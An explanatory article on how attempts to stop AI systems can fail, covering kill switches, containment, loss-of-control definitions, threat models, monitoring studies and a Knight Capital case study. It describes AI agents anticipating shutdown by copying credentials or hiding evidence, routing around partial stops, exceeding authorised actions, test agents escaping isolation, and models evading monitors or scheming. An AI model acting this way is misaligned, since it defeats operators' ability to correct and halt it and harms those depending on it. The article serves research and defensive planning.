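# How attempts to stop an AI system can end in loss of control

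## What it takes to stop an AI system

Loss of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most writing on the subject concerns future systems, although AI systems have already gone past their limits in smaller ways that people could repair. A system's operators are the people or organisation running it, with authority to change, restrict or stop it. They may not always be able to prevent loss of control by switching off a misbehaving system, because trying to stop it may sometimes make the situation worse.

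Fiction made this pattern familiar. In the 1991 film *Terminator 2*, the operators of a military AI system panic and try to shut it down, and the system responds by starting a nuclear war. The sections below examine whether the pattern also appears in accidents, incidents at AI companies, experiments and planning exercises.

### Models, agents and permissions

Current AI systems are built around a model, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers produce by training the model on data. The weights are stored as a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, and one organisation can run thousands of copies at once.

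A model that only answers questions affects the world mainly through the people who read the answers, while an agent acts more directly. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model and a harness, which is software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines what the agent can do. A tool is any program the model can call on, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment system. Permissions set what the agent may do with each tool, so an agent may be allowed to read invoices but not to pay them. To use a tool, the agent usually has to present credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that other computers accept as proof of identity.

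Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task. Operators cannot always see these sub-agents, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### The parts of a stop

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent begins to pay the wrong ones. The quickest response is to type an instruction to stop, but the instruction is just another input to the model, and as Homeland Security Newswire points out, it does little if the agent can still use its tools. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The drill has to cover agents working as a team. Stopping an agent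 without relying on its obedience takes several separate steps.

Operators first have to find every running copy of the system. Powerful systems run across many machines, so ending one program on one server stops only one copy. Scribner (2026) writes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, "There's no single plug to pull." The six agencies recommend a registry, a list of every authorised agent that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. This is feasible for a company's own agents but much less so for an attack on national infrastructure. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point was discussing such an attack when she said, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

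Revoking an AI system's credentials can make up for a search that missed some copies, since a surviving copy can do little if other computers refuse its requests. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way. According to Scribner, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

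Whether revoking an AI agent's permissions stops it depends on how the system was set up beforehand. Some systems check permissions only at start-up and rely on the stored result afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners worry that an attacker could exploit an outdated approval, but the same gap could let a malfunctioning agent continue after its operators withdraw permission. If five agents share a key and one malfunctions, cancelling the key also stops the other four. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert therefore advises firms, in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, to inventory their agents and give each workload an identity whose access they can revoke.

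The next step is containment, which means cutting the system off from the computers, networks and credentials it needs to act. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. An agent's harness can run on a company's computer while its model runs in a provider's data centre, so there is more than one connection to cut. Containment also does not recall instructions the agent has already sent. If the payment agent sent an instruction to a bank a minute earlier, the bank's system may still carry it out, and staff have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether it can still be cancelled.

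Securing the weights is mainly the developer's job. Ending every running copy of a model leaves the weights file intact, so the developer can restart the model later. But an intruder who has copied the file can also run the model elsewhere, as could an agent that had sent the file to another machine. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can close their own service, but they cannot recall the downloaded copies.

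Someone must also accept the losses that stopping a system causes. The company with the faulty agent must pay its suppliers some other way. A developer that withdraws a model loses income and disrupts every firm that has built the model into its work, which can mean thousands of firms. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could itself do economic harm if someone triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards". *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book against building superhuman AI, puts great weight on the developer's lost income. According to the page, companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident and left the models online. The page is advocacy, and it infers a general reluctance to shut models down from the companies' conduct up to 2025,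 but the financial incentive it identifies is real.

### Speed, dispersal and dependence

Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked a visiting AI specialist whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. The specialist's answer became an essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The essay examines what makes any kind of system hard to shut down, a quality for which the specialist coined the word "un-unpluggability". It leaves aside whether an AI system would have a reason to resist being switched off.

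The essay names six properties that can make an AI system hard to stop, and any one of them can be sufficient if it is strong enough. Rapidity means that harm arrives faster than people can react, even if they are ready to shut the system down. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice the system's growing power or harmful ends until late. In practice, early warning can partly make up for slow reactions, and fast reactions can partly make up for a late warning. Robustness means that the system has no single point of failure, so operators must find and deal with every component that could keep it going. Expansionism, the essay's word for replication and growth, adds new components while they search. Dependence means that other valuable things would fail along with the system. Defence covers anything the system might do to prevent or deter a shutdown, from spreading propaganda to using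 weapons.

Three of the six can arise without a hostile AI, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build them in. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect, and they plan for someone pulling the power supply out of a server. Companies competing for customers want fast systems that people come to rely on. The writer expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might do as much as economic need to block a shutdown. Dependence also makes it unclear who the "we" in the officials' question is, since people who would lose a livelihood or a comfort have a reason to oppose a shutdown.

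Nearly all the supporting examples in *Can't we just unplug it?* are analogies to large banks, flash floods, the internet and invasive species. They show that some systems are very hard to stop, but not how hard it would be to stop any given AI system. Practitioners also make a distinction that the essay mostly does not, between, for example, a hospital halting its own scheduling agent and a government halting every copy of a popular model. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a company that tracks AI agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch was close to impossible and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He was more optimistic about a firm stopping its own agents, and he thought existing cyber defences still worked, though against faster opponents.

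### Escalation and the five decision points

People who handle incidents use "escalation" in two senses. One is moving to a stronger measure, as when an operator blocks one tool and an hour later cuts the agent's whole network connection. The other is passing a problem to a superior, as when a technician telephones the head of security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use the second sense when they advise that agents should "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers" in uncertain situations. In this section, "escalation" has only the first sense, and the second is called "referral upward". The distinction matters because referral upward takes time, and the system may keep running while the technician waits for an answer. Planners try to shorten the wait with escalation ladders, which assign each stronger measure to a higher authority in advance, and with circuit breakers,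 which trip automatically when the system crosses a limit.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. For an emergency stop, it helps to divide the loop into five decision points that apply to every case: noticing a signal, diagnosing it, deciding to stop, carrying out the stop, and restarting.

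People may not notice that an AI system needs to be stopped, because a monitor can be running and still give no signal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten monitoring trials. Scribner reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. Because Anthropic's researchers designed the attacks for the test, these figures do not measure how often monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour.

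Staff who receive a signal must then diagnose its cause. When several agents share a task, each keeps its own partial record, so staff may be unable to tell which one caused an error. The security company CrowdStrike launched a tool that terminates an agent, blocks its restart and cuts its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga replied that stopping an agent was easier than knowing in time which one to stop.

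It may be unclear who has the authority to stop an AI system. If an agent is part of software that a company buys from a vendor, both the vendor and the company's head of information technology have a claim to that authority. The NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, who monitors it and who reviews incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Even a person with clear authority may fail to decide. Chin and colleagues list decision paralysis and rigidity among the ways a control loop breaks down.

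To carry out the stop, operators have to perform the acts described above in a workable order and soon enough. Restarting is a separate decision, because pressure to resume the service begins as soon as it stops. Operators can restore an earlier version that they know behaved well, but this does not correct the customer records that the agent altered in the meantime, and the fault may return if the diagnosis was wrong.

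### Four ways a stop attempt can fail

The following classification sorts failed attempts to stop an AI system by what goes wrong. It is not taken from the literature. The company with the payment agent can illustrate each kind of failure.

**Shutting down an agent can increase the harm if staff misdiagnose the fault.** Suppose the agent is paying the wrong suppliers because someone has corrupted the list of bank accounts. Staff blame the agent and shut it down correctly, but the losses grow because the backup system they switch to reads the same list and has permission to make larger payments.

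**A partial stop can leave the system another way to complete its task.** A partial stop blocks one behaviour, tool or copy while the system, or others like it, keeps running. For example, staff might remove an agent's access to the bank while it is trying to make a transfer, but leave its email account open. The agent could then email a colleague in accounts and ask them to make the transfer. It needs no malice or wish to survive to do this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give a comparable example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots.

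**The system foresees the stop and acts first.** For example, an agent reads in the company's email that staff plan to replace it on Friday, and on Thursday it copies its credentials to another machine or hides the evidence against it. This failure requires more of the system than the others do, because the system must learn of the plan, have a goal that the stop would frustrate, and be able to act against the plan.

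**Stopping an AI system that people depend on can do harm, and fear of that harm can delay a shutdown.** Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers starts making wrong payments. Managers know that a shutdown will leave suppliers unpaid, so they may wait for more proof while the wrong payments continue. If they shut the agent down at once, a small supplier may be unable to pay its own staff. Managers who try to avoid both outcomes may settle for a partial stop.

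The opposite error is to stop a system too late. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI has since rebuilt its response procedure. An AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Scribner reports OpenAI's own estimate that its current monitoring, which it overhauled after the attack, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

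The 30-minute rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. It should result in fewer late stops but more interruptions to harmless work, and perhaps more stops based on a wrong diagnosis. A stop does not necessarily cause the harm that follows it. The system might have done the same damage, or worse, if its operators had left it running, so judging an intervention means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it.

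## How researchers define and model loss of control

Suppose a company's payment agent sends money to the wrong suppliers for an afternoon, until staff cancel its credentials. Whether the company lost control depends on the definition, because researchers and lawmakers disagree about how long a failure must last and how hard it must be to end. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reviewed the definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus. Older industries have no shared definition to borrow either. Car-safety regulators use "loss of control" for a skid, and in cybersecurity it can mean that someone has gained access to personal data without permission.

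### Which failures count

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, defined loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this definition did not address cases in which people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition includes these cases by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. The payment agent meets neither definition, because staff stopped it by cancelling its credentials.

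The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even temporarily. Read literally, this would include the case above, because the company could not reliably direct its agent that afternoon. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the United States in September 2025 is broader still. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes a system operating beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that would include many ordinary software faults.

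Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, add a time limit. They studied coding agents used inside companies that develop AI, and they define loss of control in that setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The same stop can therefore succeed or fail depending on how fast the harm develops. A six-hour shutdown procedure is fast enough for a fault that would take a week to do serious damage, but too slow for one that would take an hour.

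Chin and colleagues object that most definitions concern control over AI systems, whereas people ultimately care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as the ability to change goals, enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit those of the larger system.

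People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. If faulty AI scheduling software halts deliveries to a city's supermarkets, the city can no longer feed itself reliably, even though the software has no power over anyone and a technician can switch it off. A shutdown can have the same effect. An operator who halts a malfunctioning delivery system regains control of the software, but the city may lose control of its food supply. Chin and colleagues allow for this by defining control relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goal. This makes their definition very broad. They say the potential for this kind of loss of control has existed for a long time, and a flood or a strike could also stop people from achieving their goals.

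The definitions mostly don't specify how control is lost. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control, a distinction that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. For example, a bank that has let AI systems run its lending for ten years may still be able to turn them off, but have nobody who knows when to do so or how to lend without them.

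Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, similarly distinguish losing control *to* AI from losing control *of* AI. They illustrate this with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually gave up control of property and speech to a political system. The system then developed in ways nobody fully controlled, and its leaders came to maintain it mainly for its own sake. The comparison is loose, but it shows why the moment of loss can be hard to date. People who hand over control gradually may see no single point where they should stop.

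### Severity and persistence

Because the definitions conflicted, Stix and colleagues turned to the scenarios researchers had written. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing further harmful actions by the AI system and halting whatever it has already started. For example, the company with the payment agent has to cancel the agent's credentials and try to stop the transfers that the bank is still processing.

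Both axes run from 0 to 100, and a scenario's position depends on its estimated cost in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, which corresponds to human extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points.

Stix and colleagues divide the graph into three degrees. Deviation covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That is the highest economic threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as human extinction would be. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

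Failures of current systems fall near the bottom of the scale. A user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying anything. If the mistake cost $100, it would score about 14, well within the range for deviation. The user could prevent further purchases by closing the program.

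In 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no real event as large as the scenarios on their graph. One of their examples of bounded loss of control is "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux wrote that year. In it, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports almost stop working. People pull the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal. The case counts as bounded because people do eventually recover, though slowly.

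Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes of the graph, and every scenario scores the same on both. The graph therefore cannot show a disaster that someone ends within minutes or a nuisance that nobody can get rid of, and they leave such cases to future research. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in stopping AI systems, because a drastic stop makes sense against a severe fault that will otherwise continue, but much less sense against one that is nearly over.

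*The Loss of Control Playbook* also argues that society will probably face bounded or strict loss of control eventually. The argument rests on a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable AI system has, or could obtain, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues compare this state to a bomb that needs only a spark. People could create this state by giving a profitable system more and more authority, or an AI system could obtain the access for itself.

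A malfunction of the AI system would trigger the loss of control. One kind of malfunction is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intend. The other is a fault that doesn't involve the system's goals. For example, when users asked early OpenAI models about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

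Stix and colleagues argue that nobody could guarantee that a system would never malfunction, and that every change to a system or its permissions is another chance for disaster. If each of 1,000 deployments had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. But their conclusion depends on the size of the chance each time, which they do not estimate. If developers reduced the risk quickly enough with each generation of systems, the total risk could stay low indefinitely. They advise keeping AI systems out of the vulnerable state by limiting where they are deployed and what they may do, and they recommend having emergency plans ready in case that fails.

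### A threat map and a set of warning levels

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to give AI systems more authority over research, including research on the next generation of models. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how this could lead to loss of control. In this scenario, misaligned AI systems doing the research pass their misalignment on to the models they help build.

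The map applies to an AI system that a company has deployed for AI research, that is capable enough to take certain detailed actions, and that is inclined to scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developers do not share. AI companies say publicly that they already use AI systems extensively in research. It is much harder to establish whether any of those systems are inclined to scheme, because a scheming system would try to hide it. The map shows possible routes to loss of control but does not estimate how likely they are.

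Stopping an AI system is harder under this threat model than it is with a payment agent. A company that discovers misalignment in one of its research models can shut that model down, but newer models that the research model helped build may have inherited the misalignment. The company would have to check those models, perhaps without the AI systems it normally uses for this.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrow a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a threat, then watch for them. The researchers' seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

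Goal misgeneralisation means that a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end.

The evidence for these signs determines a warning level, from a baseline of 0 up to 5.

| Level | What people have observed |
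|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs in research and controlled tests only |
| 2, medium | Several studies agreeing on one sign, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different deployments, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
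| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective corrective measures, harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current warning level. Analysts might struggle to agree on one, because the signs can include ordinary errors. The paper gives insecure code as one example of goal misgeneralisation, based on a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Poor programming explains this at least as well as an unintended goal does. If such bugs count as signs, the warning level could rise simply because people use AI to write more code.

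The higher levels may also come too late to be very useful as warnings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale. An operator who wants to avoid a rushed shutdown would have to prepare at level 2 or 3, when the evidence is still open to dispute.

### Stopping as a control action

Safety engineers have a method for analysing both machines and the commands people give them. It comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that attributes accidents to inadequate control, meaning that a controller fails to keep a process within safe limits. This can happen even if every component works as its designers intended.

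Analysts apply the theory through System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. Next, analysts identify when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they ask what could cause a controller to give an unsafe command or prevent a safe command from being carried out properly.

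In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a brake command that stops an aircraft safely after landing but can cause an accident during take-off. Analysts therefore cannot judge a command without its context. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or continue it for too long.

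*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI and includes a kill switch among the commands to analyse. All four forms are possible when an operator stops an AI system. For example, a hospital might use agents to move patient records from an old database to a new one. One agent copies each record and another deletes the original. The copying agent begins to attach some test results to the wrong patients.

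**Nobody gives the order to stop.** Monitoring software flags the errors, but the hospital's IT staff expect the vendor to halt the agents, and the vendor expects the hospital to do it. Leveson and Thomas describe the underlying trade-off. If several people can each abort an operation directly, they can act quickly, but each may assume someone else is dealing with it. A chain of command makes responsibility clearer but takes longer.

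**The stop itself does harm.** If the hospital halts the agents halfway through a batch, doctors may find part of a patient's record in each database and no complete copy in either. If the agents' errors are few and minor, letting the batch finish may be safer. Leveson and Thomas also include commands that are too weak or uneven, such as braking harder on one side of an aircraft than on the other. The hospital equivalent is a stop that halts the copying agent but leaves the deleting agent running, so that original records are deleted without having been copied. This category also includes shutdowns based on a wrong diagnosis of the problem.

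**The stop comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** It comes too late if doctors have already treated patients based on the wrong results, and too early if staff have not yet saved a list of the records that the agents changed. The order matters because some steps depend on others. For example, an orderly shutdown might let the copying agent finish and save the record it has open, but the agent can't save anything if staff cancel its credentials first.

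**The stop ends too soon or lasts too long.** This form applies only to commands that continue over time. Ending a program takes an instant, but part of a stop continues because the hospital must also keep the program from restarting. If managers restart the agents after an hour because the wards are complaining, the errors will resume unless someone has found the cause. If the agents stay off for weeks, staff may keep results on paper and introduce new mistakes when they type them in.

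Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. A system may also fail to comply when an operator gives the right stop command at the right moment. Leveson and Thomas address this problem in the last step of the analysis, since they do not assume that anything obeys its controller. The problem also arises in Barrett and colleagues' kill-switch example, where an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended and complies only with commands that do not interfere with its own goals.

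STPA identifies possible failures without estimating how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative method and rejected it, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so they had no cases from which to calculate a rate. They also warn that different analysts would draw different diagrams from the same documents. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains AI. They left out systems that modify their own training and teams of interacting agents, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI more capable than people.

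### How strong the evidence is

A framework can describe how loss of control might happen without showing that any AI system could cause it. Uuk and colleagues examined how well experiments support the concern, selecting 19 studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. They considered only active loss of control by systems that seek power.

Three of the researchers rated each study on whether the experiment measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A study that failed on any of these questions counted as speculative. A study with mostly cautionary ratings could make a property weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the result was negative. Only a study with mostly good ratings could make a property highly plausible or highly implausible.

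Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, although the prompts in these experiments were often artificial. Evidence for reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, was consistent across two studies. The evidence for agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation came from few studies or narrow experiments.

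Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. The study with the best methods found evidence against it, and the two studies that supported it could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human help, was rated speculative because its two studies had conflicting results.

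Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control as a whole to be weakly plausible. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. The rating was no higher even though their sample probably leaned towards studies with striking results, which attract more attention. The main weakness was that no study gave good grounds for expecting the same result in ordinary use. For the most dangerous properties, such grounds may never exist, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to find out whether anyone could recapture it. The rating covers only systems available up to mid-2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

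Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict failures. They drew on the idea, from psychology and criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of these factors in 13 models, and scored each model for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring.

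Multiplying the three factors gives an overall loss-of-control score, so a model is rated a high risk only if it scores high on all of them. If each factor ran from 0 to 1, a model scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would have an overall score of 0.081, lower than the 0.125 for a model scoring 0.5 on every factor.

To check the scores, Huang and colleagues tested the models in 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for 400 cases in total. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and a second AI model reading the record afterwards did not notice. The models' overall scores correlated with their average failure rates at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when each combination of model and scenario was counted separately.

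The higher figure is imprecise because it is based on only 13 models. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Even that probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the models as independent when five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Researchers can use simulated failures to show that short, cheap tests help predict which models will misbehave in longer, more elaborate ones. A developer could use the short tests to decide which models to study more closely. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, performed similarly on capability tests, but GPT-5.2 failed less often in the simulated scenarios. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in how well the two models evaded monitoring, which a capability test alone would have missed.

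The simulations cannot show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. Some correlation is unsurprising, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three factors that make up the score. The monitoring model reads the record only after the agent has finished, so the failure rate measures missed detection, not whether an operator who noticed the problem could have stopped the agent or what harm the attempt would have caused.

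### The operator's response as a cause

Most of this literature describes operators' responses that can come too late or have no effect, but rarely ones that cause harm themselves. All seven signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues watch for are behaviours of AI systems. Apollo Research's threat map includes only pathways that an AI system carries out without human involvement, so a manager's mistaken shutdown would not appear on it. Stix and colleagues recognise that people's bad decisions can create a state of vulnerability, but in their account the loss of control always starts with a malfunction of the AI system.

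Systems engineers give operators a larger role in their models of loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues built a model of a typical AI company from developers' published safety frameworks, legislation and other public documents, then looked for commands that nobody was clearly responsible for giving. The documents described a power to pause, restrict or reroute an agent's work but did not say who held it. They named someone who could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could narrow one. Companies may have assigned these powers internally without saying so publicly.

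Carlucci and colleagues also found that delays in monitoring and intervention could make an otherwise valid command ineffective. But their example company is a composite, and Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their method on a generic intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, so neither example records a stop that an operator carried out.

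## Knight Capital, 2012: a repair that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American trading firm Knight Capital was flooding the stock market with unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix it, but their repair spread the fault to more of the firm's computers. The program used no AI. The main source is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which closed the investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

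### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to exchanges. It could split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. For example, it might send an order for 1,000 shares as five orders for 200 each. Knight's system had to count the shares bought and stop the router from sending more child orders once the total reached 1,000.

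An old function called Power Peg relied on a count of the shares already filled to know when to stop sending child orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg, so if anyone activated it again, it would keep sending child orders after the customer had all the shares.

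In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. On a server with the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the NYSE scheme, but on a server with the old code it still activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

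When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

Over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders in response to 212 customer orders. They produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. (The SEC's press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the settlement gives it as the number of completed trades.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

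The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight made up more than half of the trading. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, after closing at $3.50 the night before. Knight first put its trading loss at $440 million, then reported $461.1 million in October. On the severity scale that Stix and colleagues devised for AI, this would score about 59, just within the range for deviation, the mildest of their three degrees.

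### Warnings without a diagnosis

Knight did worst at two of the five decision points in a stop, diagnosis and the decision to stop, but it also missed an early chance to notice the fault. At 8:01, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Orders for early trading triggered the emails, and the underlying cause was the same missing code. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

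The trouble was obvious after 9:30. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that, according to the NYSE's chief executive, the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes". Senior staff at Knight could also see large holdings building up in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and showed delayed figures when trading was heavy.

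Knight's staff knew something was wrong, but they could not quickly trace the unwanted trades to the router because the account collected trades from several sources. They went through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

### The repair

While the router was still trading, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders kept arriving, and they now activated the broken function, Power Peg, on all eight servers.

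The SEC did not establish what the staff believed when they did this. Their action makes most sense if they thought the new code was faulty, and Knight's public statements support this reading. The next day the company linked the errors to its installation of trading software and said it had removed it, as Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos* reported. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed "a new bit of software" in a television interview quoted in Channel 4 News' *US brokers Knight Capital lose $440m on zombie trading*.

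On that diagnosis, the repair was reasonable. The errors began on the first morning that Knight used the new code, and the old version had run for years without similar errors. Programmers often undo a bad update by going back to the last version that worked, partly because they can do so before they understand the fault. But Knight's old version had worked only because no orders carried the flag, and staff restored it while orders with the flag were still coming in.

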